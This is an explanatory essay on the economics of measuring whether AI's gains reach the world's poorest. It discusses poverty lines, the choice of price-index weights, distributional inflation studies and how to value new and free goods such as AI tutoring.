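# Measuring whether AI's economic gains reach the poorest

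## What would it mean for AI's gains to reach the poorest?

Economists usually judge a household's standard of living by what it can consume, which they measure by adjusting its income or spending for the prices it faces. Artificial intelligence can change both incomes and prices. It may make tutoring, translation or basic medical advice very cheap or free, while rent and maize cost as much as before or more. Whether poor people end up better off depends on how much of each they buy, and statisticians' ability to detect the change depends on their measurement tools.

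The world's poorest people, by the usual definition, are those living below the international poverty line of $3.00 a person a day. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million of them in 2026, about one person in ten, the same proportion as in 2019. The Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that the line is derived from the national poverty lines of low-income countries and typically covers food, clothing and shelter. The line is set in purchasing-power-parity (PPP) dollars. Unlike market exchange rates, PPP rates convert between currencies so as to equalise what money buys in each country. Three PPP dollars in Rwanda are the number of Rwandan francs that buys roughly what $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021.

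### Four channels

AI could change a poor person's living standard through their money income, the prices they pay, free services, and public services such as schools and clinics.

Money income matters most to people who have little besides their labour, which describes nearly all poor households. The World Bank estimates that raising poor workers' earnings toward those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut poverty by nearly half. AI could raise those earnings or eliminate the jobs that provide them. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income countries, and could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. Those figures cover whole economies and may not reflect the prospects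 of subsistence farmers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits AI weather forecasts with saving small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each, though this is a best case, not an average. To measure changes in income, statisticians use household surveys, which record what families earned or consumed, and compare the results over time.

AI can also affect households through prices. If it makes a pharmacy cheaper to run and the pharmacy passes the saving on to customers, the same wage buys more. But AI can push prices up too, for instance by worsening electricity shortages. A price index measures such changes only for things households pay for, so the steep fall in the price of AI itself has no direct effect on the index for a family that spends nothing on it.

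When a farmer asks a free chatbot about a leaf disease, surveys have no spending to record and price indexes have no price to track. National accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), have long had this gap. A United Nations guidance note on free digital products cites the precedent of commercial television, where the cost of advertising is included in the price of the advertised goods and the viewing isn't counted as household consumption. The note presumes that free digital platforms would be treated similarly, although the 2025 System of National Accounts, the United Nations rulebook for GDP, describes an extended account with an alternative treatment. To measure the benefit itself, economists estimate consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its user beyond what the user pays. GDP-B, a proposed extension of GDP, would add that surplus for new and free goods.

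Public services may be where AI has done most for very poor people so far, and the standard instruments are weakest there. The World Bank reports that Rori, a tutoring system in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a full year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 a student. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye problems by 40%. A consumer price index misses both gains if the services are free, because it gives no weight to services on which households spend nothing, as the IMF's *Concepts, Uses, and Classifications of Consumer Price Indices* explains. Most poverty surveys also leave out free schooling and health care. National accounts include them but conventionally value them at what they cost to provide, so a $5 programme that teaches a year of mathematics is recorded as $5.

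The omission is large. In *Revisiting Global Poverty Reduction*, Gethin includes public education, health care and other in-kind transfers in the poverty estimates, and finds that public goods amount to 30% of global GDP and account for about 20% of the fall in global poverty since 1980. The remaining option is to measure outcomes such as test scores or health directly, but the World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

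The channels overlap, which creates a risk of double counting. If a free weather forecast saves a harvest, the benefit already shows up in the farmer's income, so adding a separate value for the forecast as a free service would count the saved crop twice.

### Nominal and real

Nominal income is income before adjusting for price changes, and real income is what that money can buy. To convert nominal income into real income, statisticians start with a basket, which is the set of goods and services a household buys and the share of its spending that goes to each. A price index measures how the cost of the basket has changed by averaging the price changes, weighted by those shares. Statisticians call a price index a deflator when they use it to convert nominal amounts into real ones.

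Meyers, Paulin and Thiel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics give a recent case. The average American household spent 1.8% more in 2024 than in 2023, while consumer prices rose 2.9%, so its real spending fell by about 1.1%. (Strictly one should divide 1.018 by 1.029, but for small changes subtraction comes to nearly the same thing.)

The weights are hard to choose because people buy different quantities once prices have changed. Suppose a family buys only food and tutoring, and spends $100 in each of two years.

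| | Price, year 0 | Quantity, year 0 | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (kg) | $1.00 | 80 | $1.20 | 70 |
| Tutoring (hours) | $10.00 | 2 | $2.00 | 8 |

Write p for price and q for quantity, with a subscript for the year, and let Σ mean "add up over all goods". The Laspeyres index prices the old quantities, the Paasche index prices the new ones, and the Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

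- Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ = (96 + 4) / (80 + 20) = 1.00
- Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ = (84 + 16) / (70 + 80) = 0.67
- Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = 0.82

The family's nominal income is the same in both years. Its real income is unchanged if nominal income is divided by the Laspeyres index, 50% higher with the Paasche index, and about 22% higher with the Fisher index.

All of these figures are arithmetically correct. The old basket still cost $100 in year 1, so the family could have bought it again but chose something else. The family is presumably better off, and the Laspeyres index misses that. The Paasche index errs in the other direction because it values eight hours of tutoring at $10 each, a price at which the family had bought only two. The formulas give similar results in an ordinary year, but their results differ more here because one price fell by 80% while the other rose. Official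 indices mostly follow the Laspeyres pattern, since statisticians already have the old quantities when the new prices come in. Statistics Canada, in *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*, describes a fixed-basket formula of this type.

Economists also express such a gain as a sum of money. Compensating variation is the payment that would leave someone as well off as before a change. After a price rise it is money the family would need to receive. After a price fall it is negative: an amount one could take away without leaving the family worse off than it started. If e(p, u) is the least spending that reaches living standard u at prices p, then

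compensating variation = e(p₁, u₀) − e(p₀, u₀).

In the example, the second term is $100. The first term is at most $100, because the old basket still costs that much. How far below $100 it is depends on how readily the family would swap food for lessons, which the table doesn't show.

Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would pay for something minus the price they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $5 for an hour's advice and gets it for $1 has a surplus of $4, or $5 if the advice is free. Consumer surplus comes close to compensating variation (with the sign reversed) when the good takes up a small part of the buyer's budget. The two diverge when a price change makes the buyer noticeably richer or poorer, as a change in the price of food does for a very poor family. A person living on $3.00 a day cannot pay much for anything, so a low dollar figure is weak evidence of a low benefit.

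### Engel's law and two meanings of "poor"

In 1857 Ernst Engel proposed that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its spending that must go on food. He also called that share, other things being equal, "the best measure of the material standard of living of a population" (quoted in *Engel's Law Around the World 150 Years Later*).

Recent surveys fit the law well. Food makes up about two-thirds of poor people's consumption in Rwanda, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Poverty Profile* (2025). In the United States, the highest-income fifth of households spent an average of $16,989 on food in 2024, about 11% of their total spending of $150,342. The lowest-income fifth spent $5,498 on food, about 16% of their total of $35,046. The food figures come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, and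 the totals from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025).

A much higher figure of 33% is also cited for that American group, but it measures food as a share of pre-tax income, and a price index needs food's share of spending. These households spend about twice their pre-tax income, partly because they include retired people living on savings. The Rwandan and American spending totals also differ in what they include (the Rwandan one counts food the family grew, the American one counts pension contributions), but that would move the shares by a few percentage points, and the gap between them is about fifty points.

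"Poor" has two meanings in this field. It can mean the bottom income groups within a country, as in statistics for rich countries, or people below a fixed international poverty line. The lowest-income fifth of American households spent an average of $37,935 each in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Even if each of those households had 2.4 members, the national average, that would be about $43 a person a day, roughly twelve times the international poverty line after adjusting for American inflation since 2021. Every country will always have a bottom fifth, even if nobody remains below the international line.

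A result about poor people in a rich country does not carry over to poor people in a poor country, or the reverse, partly because the two groups spend different shares of their budgets on food. A 10% rise in food prices costs the poor American household about 1.6% of its budget. It costs the poor Rwandan household nearly 7% if the family buys all its food, but may leave the family better off if it sells more food than it buys. The groups also differ in their access to electricity and the internet. Only 53.2% of households in Rwanda's poorest fifth get electricity from the grid or from solar panels, though that is up from 9.0% in 2016–17. The World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. An American survey of who uses chatbots is therefore a poor guide to who uses them in such places.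 Conversely, a text-message tutor that achieves a great deal in Ghana, where help with mathematics may be scarce, could add little for a poor pupil in Ohio who already has a laptop and a qualified teacher.

### Why one deflator cannot serve everyone

When all prices rise by 10%, one deflator suits rich and poor alike, whatever its weights. A single deflator becomes less accurate when relative prices change a lot. As a crude picture of an economy in which AI cuts the cost of most things but not of food, consider what happens if food prices rise by 10% and all other prices fall by 10%. The cost of living rises by 3.3% for the poor Rwandan household, which spends two-thirds of its budget on food. It falls by 7.7% for the richest fifth of Americans and by 6.9% for the poorest fifth, so in this one respect poor Americans are far more like rich Americans than like the world's poorest people. A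 deflator that gave food half the weight would show no change in the cost of living for any of these groups.

Statistical agencies routinely apply a single deflator, often without harm. Meyers and colleagues use one national inflation rate, 2.9%, to conclude that real income rose in 2024 for every American income group except the highest. That conclusion is safe enough for the lowest fifth, because its income rose 6.8% and its own inflation rate would have had to be more than twice the national one to overturn the result. Using a single deflator would be too risky after price changes as large as those in the tutoring example.

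One remedy is to give each household its own deflator. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda used to apply one index to everyone in a region, whatever they bought. For its 2023–24 survey, it switched to a separate Paasche index for each household, which in effect values every household's consumption at the national prices of January 2024. This accounts for differing baskets within a country over a single year. It still requires a choice of reference prices, and after a large shift in relative prices, the measured growth can depend on that choice. The consumption of the family with the tutor grew by 50% at year 0 prices but not at all at year 1 prices.

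## Whose basket does an official price index follow?

Rwanda's practice of giving each household its own deflator is unusual. Most statistical agencies base a consumer price index on the spending of the whole market, according to Martin, writing as an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To calculate food's weight, for example, they divide all households' spending on food by all households' spending on everything. The basket of a family that spends nine times as much as another family therefore counts nine times as much.

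The economist S. J. Prais worked this out formally in the late 1950s. Suppose the price of good i rises by rᵢ, household h devotes a share sₕᵢ of its budget to that good, and its total spending is Eₕ. Then

- the household's own inflation is Rₕ = Σᵢ sₕᵢrᵢ
- the official index rises by Σₕ EₕRₕ / Σₕ Eₕ
- an index that counts every household equally rises by Σₕ Rₕ / H, where H is the number of households.

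Prais called the official kind of index plutocratic, and economists call the equal-weight kind democratic. The plainer names are expenditure-weighted and household-weighted.

### Two households and one index

A hypothetical country has two households, a poor one that spends $1,000 and a rich one that spends $9,000. The rich household spends a fifth of its budget on services that AI makes cheaper to provide, and the poor household buys none of them. The price of these AI-exposed services falls by 30%, the price of food rises by 5%, and other prices stay the same.

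| | Poor household | Rich household | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Share spent on food (price up 5%) | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Share spent on AI-exposed services (price down 30%) | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| Share spent on everything else (no change) | 40% | 70% | 67% |
| Change in the cost of living | +3.0% | −5.5% | −4.65% |
| Change in real income if money income is the same | −2.9% | +5.8% | +4.9% |

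The last column shows the official index, which falls by 4.65% because 90% of its weight comes from the rich household. Official statistics would therefore show real income up by about 4.9% (1 divided by 0.9535), even though the poor household can buy about 2.9% less than before. The poor household's weight is so small that its cost of living would have to rise by 49.5% before the official index stopped falling.

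The official figure is a sound measure of the national total. The two old baskets together now cost $9,535 instead of $10,000, a fall of 4.65%, and an economist needs that number to work out how much the country consumes. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to judge whether the poor household is better off.

A household-weighted index does only slightly better here. It falls by 1.25%, the simple average of +3% and −5.5%, so it would show a real gain of about 1.3% for the poor household, which in fact lost. Equal weights make the average fairer, but finding out what happened to the poor household requires calculating its index separately.

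The example is deliberately extreme (software's weight in the actual US index is far below 18%), and it ignores how baskets change as people become richer or poorer. In practice the two kinds of index can be close. *On Plutocratic and Democratic CPIs* shows that the gap between them is the product of income inequality and how closely price changes track the goods' income elasticities, meaning how fast spending on each good grows as people get richer. In the example, the rich household's weight is 0.4 higher in the official index than in the household-weighted one, and its inflation is 8.5 percentage points lower than the poor household's. Multiplying the two gives the 3.4-point gap between the indices. If all prices had changed by the same percentage, there would have been no gap, even with unequal incomes.

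Agencies have a practical reason to use expenditure weights, which need only market totals. As the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) points out, the data for a household-weighted index would be much harder to collect. Fisher's *Price Index Aggregation* (2005) argues that any set of weights rests on a value judgment about the distribution of income, and that neither expenditure nor household weighting is satisfactory except in very special circumstances.

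Britain's Office for National Statistics launched the Household Costs Indices in December 2023, with separate figures for groups such as income tenths, tenants and pensioners. Within each group, every household counts equally. *Improving price level data for different household groups* (Randolph, Spowage and colleagues, 2024) reports that inflation on this measure peaked at 13.6% for low-income households in October 2022, 2 percentage points above the rate for high-income households. British benefits, however, generally rise with the ordinary consumer price index.

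### American inflation by income group

The United States has the longest recent series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage* presents research indices for each fifth of urban households, ranked by income after an adjustment for household size. The Bureau keeps the official price data but replaces the national spending shares with each group's own. From 2006 to 2023, inflation averaged 2.66% a year for the poorest fifth and 2.38% for the richest, a gap of 0.28 points a year that added up to 7.7 points over the whole period. Another version, which runs to 2022, takes better account of people switching between goods as prices change and has a larger gap of about 0.41 points a year.

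These figures suggest that weighting households equally would have changed the official American inflation rate very little. The official index rose by 2.48% a year over the same period. The simple average of the five groups' inflation rates was 2.52%, only 0.04 points higher. This average approximates a household-weighted index because each fifth contains about the same number of households. One reason for the small difference is that spending is less unequal than in the two-household example. In 2021 the richest fifth accounted for 33.2% of urban spending and the poorest fifth for 11.4%, a ratio of about three to one. Separate indices for rich and poor households reveal considerably more than a single household-weighted index would.

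The inflation gap between rich and poor isn't constant either. In August 2008, inflation was 1.38 points higher for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. From March 2015 to December 2016 it was higher for the richest fifth, by 0.31 points in February 2016. By the summer of 2022 it was again higher for the poorest fifth, by about 0.8 points. The gap depends largely on which prices are rising. Rent, for instance, made up 14.8% of the poorest fifth's spending in 2021 and 3.8% of the richest fifth's, so in 2023 it added 1.2 points to the poorest fifth's inflation and 0.3 points to the richest fifth's.

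Small annual gaps can still matter if they persist. *Distributional Consumer Price Indices* (Jaravel, 2024) builds similar indices from public data and finds that prices rose by about 84% from 2002 to 2023 for Americans at the bottom of the income distribution and about 69% for those at the top. Between 2002 and 2019, the real income of the poorest fifth of households grew by 7.8% when deflated by the official index, but by only 2.4%, close to stagnation, when deflated by the index for their own income group. For the richest fifth, the same switch changes growth only slightly, from 24.6% to 25.5%.

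The choice of index also affects who counts as poor under American rules, because the official poverty line rises with the official index. By Jaravel's estimate, 2.3 million people at the end of 2023 had incomes above that line but below one adjusted for the inflation that poor households face. (This is the US poverty line, not the international one.)

Most of this gap opened up before generative AI existed. Rent, vehicles, airline fares, cigarettes and electricity account for over 60% of it. So the American figures are evidence of how far living costs can diverge under ordinary conditions, and any effect from AI would be additional.

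The poor do not always fare worst when inflation is high. Jaravel finds that between May 2020 and May 2022, prices rose by about 13% for the lowest-income Americans, 14.5% for the middle class and 14% for those at the top. Middle-class households spent more of their budgets on petrol and cars, which had become much more expensive. Luduvice, Truss-Williams and Walker (2025) note that low-wage workers also had unusually high real wage growth in the recovery from the pandemic, while real wages fell for workers in the middle and at the top. A group can face higher inflation than others and still gain on them if its wages grow fast enough. In the European Union, by contrast, lower-income households had higher inflation, and the gap remained after energy prices eased, according to the OECD's *The uneven impact of high inflation*.

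### A different index gives a smaller gap

Some economists think the American gap comes largely from what the consumer price index covers, which is mainly what people pay out of their own pockets. The Federal Reserve prefers a second US index, for personal consumption expenditures. It includes health care that the government buys for people through Medicare and Medicaid, and bank services that customers pay for indirectly by accepting low interest on their deposits.

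*Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2025) calculates this second index for each income group. By this measure, inflation from 2000 to 2023 averaged 2.28% a year for the poorest fifth and 2.21% for the richest. The consumer price index gives 2.76% and 2.47% for the same period, a gap four times as large. Until 2012, inflation was about 0.3 percentage points a year higher for the poorest tenth than for the richest tenth, but from 2012 to 2023 it was lower for the poorest tenth.

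The reversal comes mostly from financial services and insurance. Their prices rose by 3.4% a year, and they make up 11.0% of the richest fifth's consumption but only 4.5% of the poorest fifth's. Households aren't billed for many of these services, so researchers have to decide which households consumed them. Gindelsky and Martin allocate them by asset holdings, which assigns most of them to the rich. They mention a parallel study by Carloni that starts from what households report paying for financial services and also defines income differently. Carloni finds persistently higher inflation for low-income groups.

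This dispute matters less than it may seem when the question is about poor households. The gap narrowed because the rich faced faster-rising prices for financial services, which doesn't make a poor family's rent or groceries cheaper. There is good reason to use the broader index to compare national income across groups, but the consumer price index is probably better for measuring what a poor household can afford from its own wages. It does leave out Medicaid, which many such households rely on.

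### Price differences inside a category

Researchers using official price data have to assume that everyone faces the same price change within a category, whichever index they start from. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has 243 categories of goods and services. If the price of supermarket-label bread rises by 30% and the price of artisan loaves by 10%, the official data contain one figure for bread, and researchers apply it to rich and poor alike.

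Barcode records can show how inflation differs between households within the index's product categories. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2018) uses purchases scanned by about 50,000 American households between 2004 and 2015, mostly of food, toiletries and household supplies. For products on sale in consecutive years, inflation averaged 1.87% a year for the poorest fifth of households and 1.21% for the richest fifth, a gap of 0.66 points. When Jaravel repeated the calculation for packaged goods using official categories and prices, the gap was only about 0.27 points, around 40% of the gap in the barcode data.

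The 0.66 figure covers only products that stayed on the shelves. Richer households also devoted a larger share of their spending on the goods studied to new products, about 10% against 8% for the poorest fifth, and a wider choice has some value. Including an estimate of that value raises the gap to 0.88 points. The estimate depends on how readily shoppers substitute one product for another, and under different assumptions the gap ranges from about 0.74 to 1.01 points.

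Gaps of this size do not apply to a whole household budget, because the purchases in the scanner panel made up only roughly 13% of spending for the poorest fifth and 5% for the richest. If a household's inflation on 13% of its budget is 0.4 points higher than official data suggest, its overall inflation is about 0.05 points higher. Jaravel found a gap of around 0.35 points a year for the full basket, using official price data. It is unknown whether official data miss as much for rent, transport or child care, because scanner data don't cover them.

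Cheap and expensive products in the same category can rise in price at very different rates, even over a short period. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2026), a study from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, followed 19,030 British households through the inflation of 2021 to 2023. It sorted the products in each of 238 narrow categories, such as colas, into ten groups by price, adjusted for pack size. Between the third quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, prices rose by an average of 36.2% in the cheapest group and 15.8% in the most expensive.

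Economists use the term "cheapflation" when the prices of cheaper products rise faster than those of more expensive products in the same category. It hurts poorer households because they buy more of the cheaper products. The average household's shopping basket became 26.2% more expensive, but the increase was about 7.5 percentage points larger for the tenth of households that spent least than for the tenth that spent most. When households were ranked by income instead of spending, the gap was 4.4 points. Almost all of the gap disappeared when Chen and colleagues gave everyone the same mix of products within each category. An official index by income group does the same, so it would have missed almost all of the gap.

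The ranking method is unlikely to have produced this result by itself. A product that happens to be cheap when researchers build the ladder may return to its normal price later, but the same method gave nearly equal price rises on every rung in four earlier periods between 2012 and 2020. There also seems to be no general rule that grocery prices rise fastest for the poor. Poorer British households did not have noticeably higher inflation on these goods in any of those four periods, whereas Jaravel found a steady gap in the United States from 2004 to 2015.

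Households avoided only a little of the price increase by switching products. Allowing for substitution lowers the average rise in the cost of living from 26.2% to about 25.2% and narrows the difference between the lowest and highest spenders from 7.5 to 7.1 percentage points. The products whose prices rose most were the ones people were least willing or able to give up. One plausible reason is that a family already buying the cheapest pasta has nothing cheaper to switch to.

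Groceries and similar goods are about a fifth of British household spending. Official categories show a gap in overall inflation between the poorest and richest tenths by income. Chen and colleagues estimate that including the hidden differences in these goods alone would widen that gap by about 0.9 points, or some 40%. Most of the remaining gap came from energy, which takes a larger share of poorer households' budgets.

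Income is also a poor guide to the inflation a particular household faces. In *A New Reason to Hate Grocery Inflation*, O'Flaherty (2026) finds that grocery inflation rates for the middle half of US households spanned 1.4 percentage points in 2019 and 4.0 points in 2022. Differences between income groups are usually under 0.5 points. In 2022, a quarter of households saw the price of the coffee variety they had bought the year before rise by 5% or less, while another quarter saw theirs rise by more than 20%. An index for the poorest fifth describes that group's average and may be far off for many families in it.

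Statistical agencies know about the problem but have no cheap solution. Randolph and colleagues reviewed the group indices that other countries publish, including those of Australia and New Zealand, and found none that accounted for price differences within categories of goods. Household scanner data would cover only 15–40% of the items in the British index. The alternatives, such as linking supermarket loyalty card data to household characteristics, would be slow and expensive.

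### Why prices might rise more slowly for the rich

Jaravel's scanner study also offers an explanation for the American gap that bears on new technology. As the economy grows and incomes become more unequal, demand rises fastest for the things that well-off people buy. Firms respond by introducing new products in those markets. The added competition forces makers of existing products to accept lower markups over cost, so prices in those markets rise more slowly or even fall.

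His example is organic food. American sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year between 2004 and 2015, compared with 2.8% for food as a whole. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004, but only 7% more in 2015. Cheaper organic food also held down the official food price index, which the government uses to adjust food stamps. So poor households' benefits rose more slowly because of price changes in products that most of them didn't buy.

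Falling prices may have increased demand in these markets, rather than the other way around, so Jaravel looked for changes in demand that had nothing to do with prices. Groups defined by age, education, race and region have different shopping habits, and some grew faster than others. He held each group's initial habits fixed and used only the change in its size to predict demand for each product. When demand for a product grew by 1 percentage point more, inflation for existing products was 0.42 points lower. Large markets that had stopped growing showed no such effect. Lower markups explained between half and all of the price response.

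He then calculated that the changing distribution of American incomes could have produced 0.34 points a year of the gap through this mechanism, about half of the 0.66-point total. Britain had no similar gap before 2020, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't operate with the same force everywhere.

### Would the same thing happen with AI?

AI could plausibly lower prices more for rich households than for poor ones. Companies that develop AI services want customers who can pay, and competition for those customers should lower prices first where they shop. Arvai's *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age* also finds that high-income Americans devote a larger share of their consumption to digitally produced products. If AI reduces costs mainly in digital work, the savings will go disproportionately to them.

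The comparison with groceries has other weaknesses. In Jaravel's account, prices fall largely because markups shrink, which happens only in markets that new products enter. But much of AI's effect might be to lower production costs. A supermarket that uses AI to waste less stock could save money on cheap bread as well as organic spinach. Who benefits would then depend more on which goods AI makes cheaper to supply and whether sellers pass on the savings, and less on demand from the rich.

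His mechanism also requires rich and poor people to buy different products, as they do in his example of Scotch whisky and cigarettes. This condition may not hold for a chatbot that millions of people use in the same form. Economists in an older tradition, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, argue that innovations start with the rich and spread to everyone as they get cheaper. Software fits that pattern unusually well, since a company can supply another copy for very little. A tutoring program is a mixed case, because the underlying model may be the same for everyone but the lessons follow the curriculum and language of the pupils whose parents pay.

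AI could also widen the gap by changing incomes, even if it had no part in producing what either group buys. If it raises incomes at the top, demand for premium goods will grow faster. Jaravel's estimates suggest that firms would respond by introducing more new products in those markets, and that inflation there would be lower. Poor households' groceries could then become relatively more expensive. The same reasoning could favour poor people where their spending is growing quickly, because firms in his data responded to growth in demand. But all of these estimates come from packaged goods in American shops, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers for AI services, or for the world's poorest, many of whom grow part of their own food.

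## Can real income be compared when the basket changes with income?

A separate price index for poor households works well as long as they stay poor. When a family gets richer, its basket changes, as Engel's law predicts. Economists call these income-dependent tastes non-homothetic. They complicate any comparison of real income over time, and they matter for AI in particular because a household that buys no AI services today may buy some once it has more money.

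### What a price change is worth to a household

As before, let e(p, u) be the least spending that reaches living standard u at prices p. If prices and the living standard both change slightly, the household's spending y changes by

dy = Σᵢ qᵢ dpᵢ + (∂e/∂u) du.

The quantity qᵢ appears because of a result called Shephard's lemma. If rice goes up by one cent a kilo and a family buys 20 kilos a month, the family needs 20 cents more to live as it did. It could save a little by switching to maize, but for a small price change that saving is negligible. The last term is the money value of the change in living standard. Dividing by y and rearranging gives

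welfare gain ≈ growth in spending − Σᵢ sᵢ × (growth in the price of good i),

where sᵢ is the share of the budget that goes to good i. Suppose a family's spending rises by 4% and food prices rise by 5%, while other prices stay the same. If food takes two-thirds of the budget, as it does for poor Rwandans, the family gains about 0.7%. If food takes a tenth, the family gains 3.5%.

Suppose the price of an hour with an AI tutor falls by 94%, from $10 to $0.60. A household that spends 1% of its budget on the tutor gains at least 0.94%, and more if it takes extra lessons. The same calculation gives zero for a household that buys no lessons at $10. That zero is exact if the household still buys none at $0.60, because the cheapest way to reach its living standard includes no lessons at either price. Other terms in the formula cover any gains through its wages or other prices.

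### When a household starts to buy

The rule fails for a household that buys nothing at the old price and something at the new one. Its old share is zero, yet it is better off. John Hicks dealt with this problem in 1940 by giving a new good a price for the period before it existed. He used the price at which demand would have been zero, which economists call the reservation price or virtual price. The arrival of a new good then counts as a price drop from the reservation price to the actual one.

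Hicks meant a price so high that nobody in the community would buy. Each household also has its own reservation price, and a poor household's is usually lower because it has less to spend. Suppose one household would start taking AI lessons at $1.00 an hour and takes ten hours a month at $0.60. If its demand curve is a straight line, its gain is the triangle between the curve and the $0.60 price, ½ × ($1.00 − $0.60) × 10 = $2 a month. The fall from $10 to $1.00 adds nothing to that gain. A poorer household with a reservation price of $0.50 gains nothing from the entire 94% fall from $10 to $0.60.

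Nobody observes a reservation price directly, so economists have to infer it from how demand responds to price. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, offers a shortcut that needs only the current price p, the quantity q and the price elasticity η (the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%):

- reservation price = p(1 + η)/η
- consumer surplus = 0.5 × pq/η

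With an elasticity of 1.5, these formulas reproduce the $1.00 and the $2 in the example. Both treat the demand curve as a straight line, which normally gives a low estimate because real demand curves tend to bend upwards at high prices, but it is hard to know how low. If the elasticity were 1.5 at every price, demand would never quite reach zero, and the surplus from a wholly new service would be pq/(η − 1), or $12 a month. That is six times the straight-line estimate of $2, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions about demand at prices that hardly anyone has paid.

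The best-known application is Hausman's (1996) *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, which estimated American demand for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal General Mills launched in 1989 alongside its existing Cheerios brands. Hausman estimated that the reservation price was about twice the actual price. From this he calculated that the official index overstated cereal prices by about 25% because it ignored the value of new brands, or about 20% after allowing for General Mills' ability to charge more for its older cereals. Some economists doubt that consumers benefit much from another flavour of Cheerios.

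The case is easier to accept for mobile phones. Hausman puts the gain to American consumers at over $50 billion in 1994 and over $111 billion in 1999. The Bureau of Labor Statistics took 15 years to add mobile phones to its consumer price index, and even then it did not adjust for the benefit of their introduction. According to Hausman, in *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, the official index of telecommunications prices rose by 1.02% a year from 1988 to 1996, while an index that included mobile phones fell by 1.28% a year.

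He considers this a worse error than using an outdated basket. When the price of a familiar good changes, an old basket captures most of the effect and misses only what people save by switching to other goods. But it misses the whole gain from a new good, because it doesn't include that good. His dollar figures are national totals, however, so they do not show how much of the gain went to poor Americans.

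People may also be unable to get a service at any price. *New Products and Price Indices*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, treats a regulatory delay as if the regulator had set a price high enough to reduce demand to zero. It estimates that voice messaging was worth about $1.27 billion to Americans in 1994, after regulation had delayed it for about ten years. By the same reasoning, a free chatbot has a prohibitive price in a village with no electricity or phone signal.

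### Why chained indices go wrong

Statistical agencies keep baskets up to date by chaining. They calculate an index for each pair of neighbouring years, using recent baskets, and multiply the results. Chaining would work well if spending shares did not depend on income, but when they do, the result can vary with the order in which prices and incomes changed.

Suppose a family always buys 100 kilos of food first and spends whatever is left on AI lessons. Food costs $1 a kilo throughout. Over some period, the price of a lesson falls from $1.00 to $0.50 and the family's spending rises from $100 to $200. The family ends up with 100 kilos of food and 200 lessons, whichever change comes first. The table shows the chained Fisher index for each order.

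| | Lessons get cheaper, then spending doubles | Spending doubles, then lessons get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget on lessons when their price falls | 0% | 50% |
| Change in the chained price index | 0% | −29% |
| Measured growth in real consumption | 100% | 183% |

The family starts and finishes at the same two living standards in both columns, so its true gain must be the same in both. Measuring that gain consistently requires fixing a set of prices and comparing what the two living standards would cost at those prices. At the original prices, the final living standard costs $300 and the original one $100, so real consumption grew by 200%. At the final prices, they cost $200 and $100, so it grew by 100%. The two answers differ because they use different prices, but neither depends on the order of events.

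The left-hand column is the likelier history for a poor family and AI. Lessons got cheaper while it was buying none, and the chained index gave that fall no weight. When the family later had money to spend, each extra dollar bought two lessons instead of one, but by then the price was no longer changing, so the index again recorded nothing. Had the price fallen by 94%, growth would have been 1,667% at the original prices and still only 100% at the final ones. (Real tastes are less rigid than this family's, so the gap would normally be smaller.)

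Chaining reliably tracks a fixed living standard as long as each link uses the basket of people at that standard in that year. It therefore suits a poverty line, which is meant to represent the same standard over time. It gives wrong results when statisticians follow households whose standard is changing.

### Correcting for the changing basket

Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, show how to repair a chained index without having to estimate the demand for every good. They define real consumption as the spending a household would need to reach its current living standard at the prices of a chosen base year. Its growth is then

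growth in real consumption = (growth in spending − the household's own inflation) / (1 + Λ).

The numerator is the first-order rule. The correction term Λ (lambda) is the percentage by which cumulative inflation since the base year is higher for a household that is 1% better off. If inflation has been lower for richer households, Λ is negative, and each extra 1% of spending counts as more than 1%. In the example, with original prices as the base, Λ is −0.5 when the family takes its first half-price lesson, so each extra 1% of spending counts as 2%.

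Statisticians can estimate Λ by comparing rich and poor households in the same year:

1. In the base year, set each household's real consumption equal to its spending.
2. Calculate each household's inflation from that year to the next, using its own basket.
3. Fit a curve across households that relates their inflation to their real consumption. The slope shows how inflation varied with living standards that year.
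4. Add up the slopes for all years since the base year. The total is Λ.
5. Use the formula to update each household's real consumption, then repeat steps 2 to 5 for the following year.

The same steps work backwards from the base year. In a simulation with known tastes, the corrected figures were almost indistinguishable from the true ones, while the errors in the uncorrected figures accumulated.

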